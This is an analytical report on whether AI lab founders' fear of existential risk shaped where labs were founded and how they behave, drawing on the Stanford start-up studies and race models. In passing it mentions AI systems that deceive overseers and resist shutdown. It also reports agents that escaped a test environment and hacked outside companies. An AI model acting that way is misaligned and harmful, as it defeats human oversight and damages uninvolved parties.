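# Whether founders' belief in existential risk predicts where AI labs are founded and how they behave

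## What is claimed about worried founders, and which labs it concerns

People who had warned that artificial intelligence (AI) might destroy humanity founded several of the companies that now build the most capable AI systems. Sam Altman and Elon Musk both gave such warnings before helping to start OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in 2015. Dario Amodei discussed the danger for years before co-founding Anthropic, the maker of Claude, in 2021. In October 2026, while preparing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*.

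Observers disagree about how much the founders' belief in existential risk explains. It may influence which AI companies exist, where they are and how carefully they work, or it may explain very little if competition and money push every company in the same direction. The question reached a wide public in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic, accused the leading companies in a post of "gambling with our lives". According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, the post drew over 110 million views, and many people learned from it that AI researchers routinely put numbers on the chance of human extinction.

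An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, such as a future in which people survive but lose control of their fate for good. Job losses and online fraud can do serious harm without being existential. People fear that AI could lead to catastrophe in two broad ways. Someone might use it to design biological weapons or cripple critical infrastructure, or an AI system might itself deceive its overseers, copy itself and resist attempts to shut it down. Researchers call a personal estimate of the chance of disaster "p(doom)". Amodei's is between 10% and 25%, but these estimates are hard to compare because "doom" covers all of these routes and people define its limits differently.

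Many of these fears centre on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. The essay *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* summarises the usual account, in which such a system could improve itself repeatedly until it could overpower humanity. A frontier lab is a company that trains some of the most capable AI models of its time.

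### Three separate claims

Commentators often conflate three claims about these founders. Each needs its own evidence, because any of them could be true while the others are false.

The claim about founding is that worried people make up a larger share of frontier lab founders than of some wider group, so it depends heavily on which group is used for comparison. The blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences. Over half put the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity at 10% or more. Compared with that group, a worried founder in 2024 is not unusual. For a lab that opened in 2010 or 2015, the right comparison is with opinion at that time, when the worry was probably much rarer.

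The location claim is that founders' belief in existential risk also helps explain where the labs are. The belief is said to bring people into particular circles of colleagues, friends and funders, which cluster in particular cities. But worried founders might equally have gone wherever engineers and investors already were, as founders of software companies generally do. In that case the belief would help explain why a lab exists but not where it is.

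The behaviour claim is that labs with worried founders act differently from other labs. They might choose unusual forms of ownership, test their models more carefully, or keep promises that cost them money. The claim could be false even if worried people had founded every frontier lab, since competition might make them all behave alike.

A July 2023 VentureBeat article illustrates how easily the claims merge. It grouped OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and Musk's new company xAI as labs bringing ideas about existential risk to the mainstream. It covers what people at those labs said and whom they associated with, but has little on whether the labs tested their models more carefully than, say, Meta did.

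### The labs and the coding rule

A lab counts as having a worried founder if, before it was founded, at least one of its founders made a dated statement that AI could cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The other labs are comparison labs, whose founders or controlling leaders either dismissed the risk or left no record of believing in it.

| Lab | Founded | Place at founding | Founders | Worried founder? |
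|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind (now Google DeepMind) | 2010 | London | Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg, Mustafa Suleyman | Yes: Legg |
| OpenAI | 2015 | San Francisco | Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others | Yes: Altman, Musk |
| Anthropic | 2021 | San Francisco | Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and five others | Yes: Dario Amodei |
| xAI (now part of SpaceX) | 2023 | San Francisco Bay Area | Elon Musk and eleven researchers | Yes: Musk |
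| Safe Superintelligence | 2024 | Palo Alto and Tel Aviv | Ilya Sutskever, Daniel Gross, Daniel Levy | Yes: Sutskever |
| Meta's AI division | 2013 | Menlo Park, New York and London | Mark Zuckerberg (controlling leader), Yann LeCun (first director) | No: both dismissed the risk |
| Cohere | 2019 | Toronto | Aidan Gomez, Nick Frosst, Ivan Zhang | No record |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 2019 | Beijing | Tang Jie, Li Juanzi and colleagues from Tsinghua University | No record |
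| Mistral | 2023 | Paris | Arthur Mensch, Guillaume Lample, Timothée Lacroix | No record |
| DeepSeek | 2023 | Hangzhou | Liang Wenfeng | No record |
| Alibaba's Qwen team | 2023 (first models) | Hangzhou | In-house team at Alibaba Cloud | No record |
| Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs | 2025 | Paris | Yann LeCun, Pascale Fung and others | No: LeCun dismissed the risk |

The count of seven Anthropic co-founders comes from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Musk's SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026 (Fortune, 2026). The lab then became SpaceXAI, and in October Musk said it would become SpaceXSI. *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive* (Chu, 2026) links the October change to President Trump's preference for the term "Super Intelligence". This report uses the old name, xAI, for simplicity.

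The twelve labs are a selection, so the five with worried founders don't show how common such founders are. Microsoft and Amazon also train large models, and their leaders have sounded untroubled. Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, called the idea of an AI overlord "overhyped" in 2018. Adding those two companies and more of the Chinese developers would enlarge the comparison group. It is debatable whether Safe Superintelligence, Cohere and LeCun's company meet the definition of a frontier lab, but they are useful here mainly because their founders' views differ so much.

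A date is needed because the head of an AI company may gain by talking about danger. Such talk can make a product sound powerful. It can also serve regulatory capture, in which firms shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage. Alexander replies that the leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies.

That reply is stronger for some founders than for others. Amodei took part in a long recorded discussion of the risk in October 2013, more than seven years before Anthropic existed. In February 2015, only ten months before OpenAI's founding, Altman published a blog post calling superhuman machine intelligence a threat to humanity's existence. Musk had been warning of the risk since at least 2014, but he had already co-founded one AI company by the time he started xAI. Sutskever satisfies the rule because he signed a public statement on extinction risk in May 2023, a year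 before Safe Superintelligence was founded, but he already had a stake in the industry as chief scientist of OpenAI. DeepMind's coding is based on Legg, who discussed the dangers of superintelligent machines in his 2008 doctoral thesis.

### Hard cases

Co-founders do not always agree. Alexander quotes a New Yorker account in which Page Hedley, whom Amodei had hired in 2017 as OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser, proposed a coalition of AI labs to avert an arms race. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, kept returning to how the company could raise more money and win. Brockman may have thought the risk was real and still ranked it below winning, so the anecdote is about priorities more than belief. OpenAI still counts as worried under the rule, because one worried founder is enough. This makes the founding claim easier to support but the behaviour claim harder, since it puts internally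 divided labs in the worried group, which weakens any contrast with the others.

Founders also leave their labs, as Musk and Sutskever both left OpenAI. According to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions*, an investor group pointed out in a letter that most of xAI's co-founders had left between February and late March 2026. The coding is still fixed at each lab's founding, because the claims concern founders, but who was still in charge may matter for a lab's later behaviour.

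DeepMind is the hardest lab to classify. Google bought it in 2014 and merged it with its Google Brain research group in 2023, so for most of DeepMind's history, people who did not found it have had the final say. *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* describes how their views differ. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in 2023 that the downside of AI was that humanity might lose control of it. Of Google's co-founders, Sergey Brin appears to have said nothing in public, and Larry Page reportedly dismissed efforts to prevent extinction as "speciesist". DeepMind clearly belongs with the worried group for the founding and location claims. For the behaviour claim, it is better to make each comparison both with and without Google DeepMind.

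Pichai also began to speak of the risk only after his company was heavily involved in AI. Such late statements do not change a lab's coding, because a leader may become worried as a result of running an AI lab and watching its models improve. The drawback of this rule is that it treats sincere late converts like people who never worried. Zuckerberg's remarks have also shifted a little. In 2016 he described fear of an AI takeover as "more hysterical" than valid, while in April 2024 he said only that models from the next year's work would not pose that kind of risk.

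The comparison group also has a weakness, because it combines people who dismissed the risk with people who have no recorded view on it. LeCun clearly dismissed the risk before he started his company. Fortune (2024) listed him among the research leaders who thought the focus on AI's threat to humanity was overhyped. The leaders of DeepSeek, Z.ai and the Qwen team appear to have said little publicly about the risk. They give few interviews in English, and one overlooked statement in Chinese could move a lab from one group to the other.

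### Predicting, causing and a fair test

A founder's belief in existential risk might help outsiders predict how a lab will act without causing the lab to act that way, just as a falling barometer predicts a storm without causing it. That may be enough for an investor or a regulator who only wants to forecast a lab's behavior, but persuading founders of the risk can make labs safer only if their belief affects what the labs do.

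If belief in existential risk predicts founders' behaviour without causing it, the most likely reason is that a third factor produces both. The obvious candidate is an early conviction that AGI is possible and will be enormously important. Someone who held that view in 2010 had reason both to fear AGI and to build it. People who feared AGI would then be more likely to found labs, even if fear never led anyone to found one. Testing whether fear itself matters requires comparing people who shared the conviction but differed in how much they feared AGI. Page, for example, reportedly expected machines to surpass people and did not mind.

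A fair test also has to look for counterexamples. For the founding claim, these include worried people who started no frontier lab, whom a list of labs necessarily omits. Paul Christiano, for example, worked on safety with Amodei at OpenAI and left in 2021, the year Anthropic began, but he founded a nonprofit research group. For the behaviour claim, the counterexamples are careless labs with worried founders and careful labs without them.

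The measure of behaviour has to be independent of founders' belief in existential risk. If a rater awards marks for publishing warnings about extinction, labs with worried founders will score higher whatever they do, so published safety scores need checking for this. Nolan counted about 94 pages of risks in Anthropic's filing of roughly 300 pages, but these disclosures are weaker evidence of behaviour than whether a lab tested a model before release or held one back to its own disadvantage.

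Finally, location could also explain differences in how the labs behave. All five labs in the table with worried founders began in London or the San Francisco Bay Area, with Safe Superintelligence also opening in Tel Aviv. Apart from Meta's, every comparison lab began in Paris, Toronto, Beijing or Hangzhou. A difference in behaviour between the two groups might therefore reflect national law, the local press or the people available to hire. This makes Meta's lab the most useful comparison for behaviour. Its location is not evidence about whether founders' beliefs predict where labs are founded, since an in-house lab usually goes where its parent company already is.

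Twelve labs are too few to prove much. If all twelve were ranked for caution at random, the five labs with worried founders would fill the top five places in only 1 of 792 possible outcomes. But at least four of the five would be in the top five in 36 of the 792, or about 4.5%.

Even this overstates the strength of the evidence, because the labs are not independent. Musk and Sutskever helped found OpenAI before they founded xAI and Safe Superintelligence, Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and LeCun led Meta's laboratory before he started his own. If each group of linked labs counts as one case, eight cases remain, and only two of them have worried founders. Chance alone would put both in the top two 1 time in 28, and at least one of them there 13 times in 28, or nearly half the time.

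## The view that founders' fear of AI made the leading labs and still shapes them

Some people who worry about AI think that founders' belief in existential risk explains most of what has happened in the industry. They say fear of AI drove a few people to start labs when hardly anyone else would have, and that it still influences whom those labs hire and how they release their models. Critics of the labs often agree about why the labs were founded. In early 2023, a commenter on the forum post *Scott Alexander reacts to OpenAI's latest post* complained that the frontrunners in the race to AGI "are all AI Safety companies", and that the people worried about AI had therefore created the race they feared.

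### The argument that believers lead the labs

By late 2023, people on internet forums about AI risk were arguing that the leading labs were founded out of conviction. In the early 2010s, they argued, investors had little reason to expect a profit from AGI soon, and talk of human-level machines could harm a scientist's reputation. The field had lived through several "AI winters", periods when funding collapsed after researchers had promised too much. DeepMind and OpenAI nevertheless made AGI their goal from the start, and Anthropic's founders still expected it when they left OpenAI. They concluded that neither money nor prestige could explain this choice, so the labs' leaders must have believed in AGI. Many of those leaders, in this view, thought that AGI could cause human extinction and that they had to build it themselves to prevent this.

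On this view, building AGI is more like the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, than like inventing the light bulb. A single organisation needs talented researchers, billions of dollars, leaders who can organise both, and an aim that most outsiders find absurd. Many companies have some of these things. The argument is that if OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic had all shut down in 2023, the remaining companies might have kept enlarging their chatbots and reached AGI decades later, by a less direct route.

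The claim that AGI looked unprofitable fits DeepMind best. By the time OpenAI started in 2015, Google had bought DeepMind, reportedly for at least $400 million, so investors could see that such a lab might be worth a lot. When Anthropic started in 2021, Microsoft had already put $1 billion into OpenAI, which was selling access to its language model GPT-3. xAI and Safe Superintelligence came after ChatGPT, when investors were competing to fund AI. The argument therefore explains only one or two of the five foundings well.

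The founders' willingness to defy the market also doesn't show that they were afraid of AI, since a conviction that AGI was possible could explain it. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, the interviewer asked Altman about his personal motive and suggested that it was largely ambition. Altman began his answer with a long-held belief about what would follow if people could work out how to build AGI. The taboo argument is good evidence for that kind of conviction, but evidence of fear has to come from elsewhere, such as Altman's blog post of February 2015.

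Sceptics of the claim that the founders were hard to replace point out that several people often arrive at the same invention at once. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone on the same day in 1876. Perhaps cheap computing power made modern AI possible, and someone was bound to use it. If a lab shut down, its staff could also start a new one. Defenders can reply that cheap hardware did not make its use for AI obvious. Even Nvidia, which now sells most of the chips for AI, was slow to prioritise neural networks.

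Since 2023, DeepSeek, Mistral and Alibaba's Qwen team have all released strong models, though none of them has a founder on record as fearing extinction. Their releases show that such labs can follow a proven method. It is less clear that they would have found it themselves, because OpenAI had already shown with GPT-3 in 2020 that enlarging a language model made it far more capable. AGI might well have come much later if DeepMind and OpenAI had closed in 2015, but if every lab with a worried founder closed today, the remaining labs would already know what to build.

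### The case for cautious people at the front

The founders usually defend their labs with a different argument, that if AGI is coming anyway, it is better for careful people to be among those who build it. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI says that its mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and that it has to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities to do this because advocacy on safety and policy would not be enough. Anthropic describes its existence as a calculated bet. In the document that sets out how its model Claude should behave, it argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, developers focused on safety should be at the frontier rather than leave it to others. Anthropic also argues that some safety research requires access to the most capable models, and that a leading company has more influence over industry norms and the law.

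The bet depends first on AGI arriving even if the founders stay out. A reader of Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, gave the usual reasoning: "Even if OpenAI were to slow down, no one else would", and American regulation would not bind other countries. To justify founding a lab, it must also be true that one lab's decision to stay out would make little difference to when AGI arrives. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* challenges this fatalism, observing that people worried about extinction had historically dismissed the idea of trying to slow AI down. If they never seriously tried, their failure to slow it is weak evidence that nobody could.

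This premise also conflicts with the forum argument. If labs exist only because a few unusual believers started them, AGI was not coming anyway, at least not soon, and the first founders cannot use its inevitability as an excuse. Both arguments can be right only if the believers sped up something that would have happened eventually. Even then, the excuse is much better for Anthropic, which entered a field that OpenAI and DeepMind already led, than for DeepMind in 2010. It is reasonable to believe both that worried founders created the race and that a later worried founder was right to join it, but the first belief makes the early founders look worse.

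The founders' bet also requires that caution can reduce the danger. In *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, Samin asks Anthropic's defenders whether it matters if the AI that kills everyone comes from Anthropic or from OpenAI. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee control of a system much more capable than people. If no developer can solve that problem in time, having a careful lab in front doesn't help and may bring the disaster closer. If patient testing and a willingness to delay a release can solve it, who is in front matters a great deal. People who disagree about the founders' bet often disagree about how hard this technical problem is.

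Careful companies can set norms only if others copy them, and there is some evidence that others do. In September 2023 Anthropic published a safety framework, a policy on which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published their own by May 2024. But the British government was pressing AI companies for such policies at the same time, so Anthropic's example may be only part of the reason.

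Finally, the founders have to be right that they are more careful than their rivals. Musk helped start OpenAI partly because he distrusted Google's control over DeepMind. Amodei's group then left OpenAI over its approach to safety, and Musk later founded xAI as an alternative to OpenAI. Each time, a founder worried about AI decided that earlier founders with the same worry could not be trusted with AGI. A new lab also must not push its rivals to hurry, but many critics think each new lab has.

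### How a founder's belief could persist

Amodei was worried about AI in 2013, but that fear cannot directly determine what thousands of employees do in 2026. Anyone who holds this view has to explain how the beliefs of a few founders come to influence a large company.

Founders' beliefs shape a lab most obviously through hiring. Founders recruit first among friends and former colleagues, who tend to share their opinions, and the lab's reputation then attracts strangers who share them too. Samin, a critic, estimates that dozens of people at Anthropic do work that makes models more powerful but would refuse to do the same work at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Samin considers this harmful because the reputation for caution draws in talent that would otherwise have stayed out. Still, the estimate describes the kind of sorting that the view requires.

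Some staff share the founders' fear. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport quotes Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, as writing in September 2026 that people there "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Hubinger put the chance of this happening within the next decade above 10%. Alignment researchers work on making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend, so they are among the employees most likely to believe this. The remark is weaker evidence of what the people who sell Claude to businesses believe.

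To keep the founders' fear common among its staff, a growing lab must attract and accept people who share it. If a lab has 100 employees who all share the fear and it grows to 1,000, the share falls to 28% when one in five new recruits has the fear, but only to 82% when four in five do. OpenAI's early recruitment seems to have been less selective in this way. Some people who knew the lab have said that far from all of its researchers were concerned about extinction.

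Founders can also build their belief into a lab through its charter, an unusual board structure or a policy on when to release a model. Staff who never think about extinction may then act as the founders wanted, because a manager expects them to complete a safety test before a launch. Determined leaders can still change course, but these arrangements can force them to do so openly and give reasons.

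People who find a company's aims foolish or unpleasant also tend to leave it, which makes those who remain more alike. The organisational psychologist Benjamin Schneider described this cycle in 1987 as attraction, selection and attrition. The cycle preserves fear of AI only if the people who leave are mainly those who do not share that fear.

Some of the best-known people to leave Anthropic, however, left because they were worried about AI. The State of AI reports that Mrinank Sharma, who led the company's research on safeguards, resigned in February 2026 with a letter saying that "the world is in peril". Coxon, who resigned in September, had spent three years working on pretraining (the first and largest stage of training a model) at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Worried people who resign publicly attract more attention than unworried people who leave quietly for a better salary, so these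 two cases can't show which group leaves more often. They do show that departures can lower the share of worried people at a lab as well as raise it. When Amodei's group left OpenAI, it probably left OpenAI with fewer worried people and gave Anthropic a staff made up largely of them.

### Imprinting and the Stanford start-ups

Sociologists have a broader theory of why founders' influence might last. In a 1965 essay on social structure and organisations, Arthur Stinchcombe noted that organisations of the same type often appear in bursts and keep features of the period when they first appeared. American industries that dated from different eras, for example, still employed different proportions of clerks, professionals and family members. Stinchcombe suggested that the old arrangement might still be the most efficient, that tradition and vested interests might protect it, or that the organisation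 might face too little competition to be forced to change.

Later writers called this imprinting, the theory that an organisation keeps features fixed by its founders and founding conditions long after those conditions change. Christopher Marquis and András Tilcsik reviewed the research in 2013 and defined the idea more strictly. Under their definition, an organisation is imprinted if it takes on features that reflect its surroundings during a short period when it is unusually open to influence, and keeps those features after the surroundings change considerably. They also argued that such periods can recur. If so, Google's purchase of DeepMind might have shaped that lab as deeply as its founding did, and the sudden success of ChatGPT might have done the same to OpenAI.

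Burton argues that founders have to rely on a mental model of the right way to organise and manage a company, which they draw from their own culture and time. Burton, James Baron and Michael Hannan studied these models in the Stanford Project on Emerging Companies, which began in 1994 and is probably the best-known test of whether founders' ideas last.

*The Road Taken* (Baron, Burton and Hannan, 1996) analysed the first 100 firms in the project, all San Francisco Bay Area technology companies less than ten years old. The researchers interviewed founders and others who had helped design each company, and asked what was meant to attach people to the firm, how managers would control the work, and what mattered most in choosing recruits. The answers clustered into four types of "blueprint".

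| Blueprint | What keeps people there | How the firm controls work | Whom it hires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star | Challenging work | Professional independence | People with exceptional potential |
| Engineering | Challenging work | Colleagues and shared culture | People with the skills for the task |
| Commitment | Attachment to the company itself | Colleagues and shared culture | People who fit the culture |
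| Factory | Pay | Direct supervision | People with the skills for the task |

The founders' blueprint helped predict which personnel policies a firm later adopted, when it adopted them, and how soon it appointed its first full-time human resources manager. Baron and colleagues suggest two reasons such choices last. Employment practices depend on one another, so a firm that spends heavily on training also benefits from careful hiring and low turnover, and changing one practice can make the others less effective. A company also needs a steady reputation among present and future employees. If a lab has recruited people by promising caution, dropping the promise may hurt it more than the promise itself did.

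The project grew to 167 firms, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Commitment Counts*, and by then the researchers were counting five blueprints, including bureaucracy and autocracy. In a 2001 article, the same three researchers found that changing the blueprint increased staff turnover, which hurt the firm's performance. The departures were concentrated among the longest-serving employees. Hannan later told Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB, 2007) that growing companies do better with bureaucratic or autocratic models, but that moving to one from a star or commitment blueprint "proves to be dangerous".

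Part of that danger may come from the circumstances in which firms change their model. Hannan also described investors pressing young companies to impose tighter controls when money was short. A firm that is running out of money is already more likely to lose staff and fail, and researchers can only partly separate the effect of the shortage from the effect of the change. The interviews took place after the companies had started, so founders may have misremembered what their firm had become as what they had planned. There is good evidence that founding models predict later personnel policy, but the claim that changing the model causes decline is plausible and less certain.

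### Why AI labs may be different

The Stanford blueprints concern how to treat employees, not a belief that the firm's own product might kill everyone. The finding that founders' ideas about hiring persist is therefore only weak evidence that their fear of extinction does. A blueprint can also help a business, or at least do it little harm, whereas acting on a fear of AI sometimes means delaying a valuable product.

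Scale is another difference. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO* put the company's valuation close to $1 trillion in 2026, before its shares were listed. OpenAI announced a funding round of up to $40 billion in 2025. Investors who provide such sums can demand far more than the backers of a small software firm. The labs also need their money repeatedly, because each generation of models has tended to cost more to train. The pressure that Hannan saw in a cash crisis could therefore be almost permanent at a frontier lab. But a lab that investors are desperate to fund can choose among them and refuse some demands, so large sums do not always weaken the founders.

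Competition probably affects imprinting more than size does. Baron and colleagues cite the economist Oliver Williamson's argument that old practices survive mainly where competition is weak, or where the cost of changing them exceeds the gain. Stinchcombe made much the same point about competition in 1965. Frontier labs compete intensely, and a few months' lead can bring in customers and researchers. Imprinting should therefore be strongest for features that put a lab at little competitive disadvantage, such as its vocabulary or the background of its staff, and weakest for a promise to stop training.

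Imprinting is also hard to distinguish from the current influence of founders who still run their labs. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all still lead the labs they co-founded. If Anthropic is cautious in 2026, its founding may have fixed that habit years ago, or Amodei may be giving cautious instructions now. The distinction matters for predicting whether a lab would stay careful under a new chief executive. Researchers could settle the question only by studying labs where worried founders have left or lost control, and there are very few of those.

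### What the view predicts

If fear of AI led founders to start the labs, worried people should be overrepresented among those who began working on AGI before it looked profitable, and unworried founders should mostly have started after it did. If competition decides everything, there is no reason to expect the early founders to be worried. An early conviction about AGI could produce the same pattern, so the fear explanation must also predict that, among people who shared that conviction, the fearful ones founded labs more often. That prediction is not obvious, because people who are alert to catastrophe tend to avoid risk, and starting a company is risky.

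If this view is right, labs with worried founders should keep behaving differently from other labs as competition increases, including in ways that cost them money. If competition determines how labs behave, they should grow more alike, and the differences that cost money should disappear first. If founders' warnings are mainly marketing, labs should differ in what they publish about danger but hardly at all in what they give up to avoid it.

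Imprinting also implies that what the founders believed at the start should predict a lab's behavior better than what its leaders say now. A lab that loses its worried founders should keep many of their habits, and a chief executive who becomes worried late, as Pichai apparently did, should find an established company hard to change. The Stanford results suggest that if a lab abandons a promise its early staff joined to keep, its longest-serving employees will be the most likely to leave, though some who object may stay if they hold shares worth millions of dollars.

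## The view that competition decides, and that fear can speed the race

Many observers doubt that a founder's beliefs can make much difference in such a competitive market. They think investors, rivals and costs push all frontier labs towards the same conduct, whatever the founders believe about extinction. Others think the belief does harm, because each founder fears AGI in someone else's hands more than in their own and so hurries to build it first. Both groups expect a race, but they disagree about how it would have gone if nobody who feared extinction had founded a lab. The first view implies that the race would have been much the same, and the second that it would have started later or gone more slowly.

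### How competition could make labs alike

The argument that competition decides begins with the cost of computing. In July 2017 OpenAI was a nonprofit with 55 staff and 600 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train most AI models. Sutskever told Musk and Brockman that OpenAI needed 5,000 GPUs as soon as possible, and that its hardware spending would have to grow exponentially every year. He estimated that Google's Brain group had about 100,000 GPUs and Facebook's AI lab had 15,000 to 20,000. His message is in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection of the founders' correspondence from 2015 to 2018.

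Donors were unlikely to pay such bills for long. By March 2018 Altman was designing a capped-return investment for large companies, and in 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion. Investors want revenue, and customers tend to buy the more capable product, so a lab that needs investors has to keep up with its rivals, whatever its founders think about extinction.

Competition can also make labs look alike without changing anyone's mind. A lab that refuses to hurry may win fewer customers, raise less money, train a smaller model and fall behind the frontier. The remaining frontier labs will then resemble one another because the most cautious have gone. If this happens often, comparing today's frontier labs will understate how much a founder's fear can change a lab's behaviour.

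Lab leaders often say they can't slow down alone. *Racing to Ruin*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), recounts an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Asked whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too, Hassabis said, "I think so." Amodei said he would prefer that, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. In July, more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta asked the American government to help build the tools for a slowdown (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). By September, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) was describing executives who wanted governments and rivals to impose restraint across the field. These statements fit the competitive account, but a leader who promises to stop if everyone else does gives up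 nothing by saying so and gains an excuse for carrying on.

People often describe the labs' position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other side does, although both would be better off if neither raced. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) lays out this reasoning and disputes it, arguing that racing adds to the danger and makes opponents more likely to race, so it may not serve even the racer's own interest.

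*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that falling behind led to unsafe choices, which is some evidence that a competitor's position in the race affects how careful it is. But a simplified game can't reproduce a founder's fear of human extinction, so the result is only a hint about how real labs behave.

But competition doesn't rule out all restraint. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The pause shows that a leading lab can stop for a while without an agreement. It is weaker evidence about founders' beliefs, since any company might stop work after such an incident for fear of lawsuits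 or lost customers.

### How fear could make the race faster

Founders usually defend building AGI by saying that it is coming anyway and that careful people should build it. Altman wrote to Musk on 25 May 2015 that humanity almost definitely could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". A founder who also thinks the winner will gain enormous power has a reason to stay ahead as well as to take part, which is how fear could speed the race.

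One founder who reasons this way might make the world safer, but when several do, each new lab gives the others a rival to fear and a reason to hurry. On this view, the founders' belief in the danger speeds the race, because people who think AGI is harmless have less reason to care who builds it. Someone who only wants to make money can be content with second place in a profitable market, but second place looks much worse to someone who thinks the winner may decide humanity's future.

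In *The Clause That Can’t Fire*, the journalist Herbst (2026) applies this argument to the labs. Herbst writes that they are "racing because of who they’re afraid of", nearly always each other, and that in 2026 they also came to fear the AI systems themselves while still fearing each other. Herbst supports this with a count of pronouns in interviews, in which four researchers called AI "they" about 40% of the time in earlier interviews and about 70% of the time in September 2026. Herbst admits that the interviewers' questions may explain part of the rise. The count concerns how researchers think about AI, and it can't show why their employers race.

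Some people who work on AI risk say that the founders of DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence all acted in the name of safety and greatly increased the danger. This could be true even if every founder was sincere, but only if the new labs sped up AI progress or made other developers less careful.

The emails contain a few examples of how that might happen. On the day OpenAI launched, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to OpenAI's staff, and OpenAI raised each founding team member's salary by $100,000. In July 2017 Sutskever reported that DeepMind had used an OpenAI algorithm to train simulated bodies to do parkour. Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder who had moved to Tesla, warned in January 2018 that a lab too small to compete with Google might be making things worse by publishing its research, because Google could copy any advance at once.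 Higher salaries mostly move researchers between labs, but shared algorithms can help the whole field. OpenAI had chosen openness partly to avoid leaving Google in control of AI.

### From DeepMind to xAI

*Ego, Fear and Money* (2023), ABS News Service's republication of a New York Times investigation, reports that Musk invested in DeepMind to be closer to the technology. Hassabis had suggested to him that superintelligent machines might follow people to Mars and destroy them there. Google then bought the lab. DeepMind's founders had insisted that an independent board oversee any AGI it built, but the ethics board met only once, in August 2015. At his birthday party in July 2015, Musk told Page that machines would destroy humanity, and Page called him a "specieist" for favouring humans over digital life.

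Musk told a court in April 2026 that this insult was the reason OpenAI exists (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*). The dates make that doubtful, because Altman had proposed the project in May 2015, and on 24 June Musk replied "Agree on all" to a plan for its staff and governance. Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk places the quarrel in 2013, which would fit Musk's account better. Either way, Altman's first email shows that the wish to beat Google did not depend on Musk's quarrel with Page.

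The distrust soon extended to people who shared the founders' worry. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be terrible because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". In September 2017 Sutskever and Brockman told Musk that they too feared Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship", and that the company structure Musk wanted would let him do the same. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* reports that they also asked Altman whether AGI was truly his main motivation. Musk left in February 2018. When he told staff that OpenAI had to move faster, one researcher called this reckless.

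Anthropic grew out of another such break. Amodei thought the Microsoft deal was making OpenAI too commercial. Five people told the Times that, before leaving, he and others had asked the board to push Altman out. An Anthropic spokeswoman denied this. About fifteen engineers and scientists then set up the new lab. Amodei still deeply distrusts Altman, according to *How to think about the AI gods* (VandeHei, 2026), a digest of the journalist Kevin Roose's book on the three best-known lab leaders. It describes Amodei as believing that he "must get there before the reckless do", but does not specify whether the reckless are in China or at OpenAI.

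Musk founded xAI in 2023, after complaining that OpenAI was training its models to lie. OpenAI's founders later wrote that he had "told us we would fail, started a competitor, and then sued us" (Fortune, 2024). Musk testified in court that AI was safe only if kept away from people seeking to profit from it, but acknowledged that xAI was a for-profit company, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026).

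A shared fear of AI did not make these people trust one another. A worried person had reason to distrust Page, who dismissed the danger, but Altman and DeepMind's Legg were worried too. Ambition may explain part of the distrust. Musk wanted to be chief executive of a for-profit OpenAI and to own more than half of it, and people who want to lead an industry can usually find fault with whoever already leads it. The history is also selective, because it includes only the quarrels that produced new labs.

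### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), published two years before OpenAI began, shows mathematically how teams that all fear a disaster can still race towards one. In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, c, between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins.

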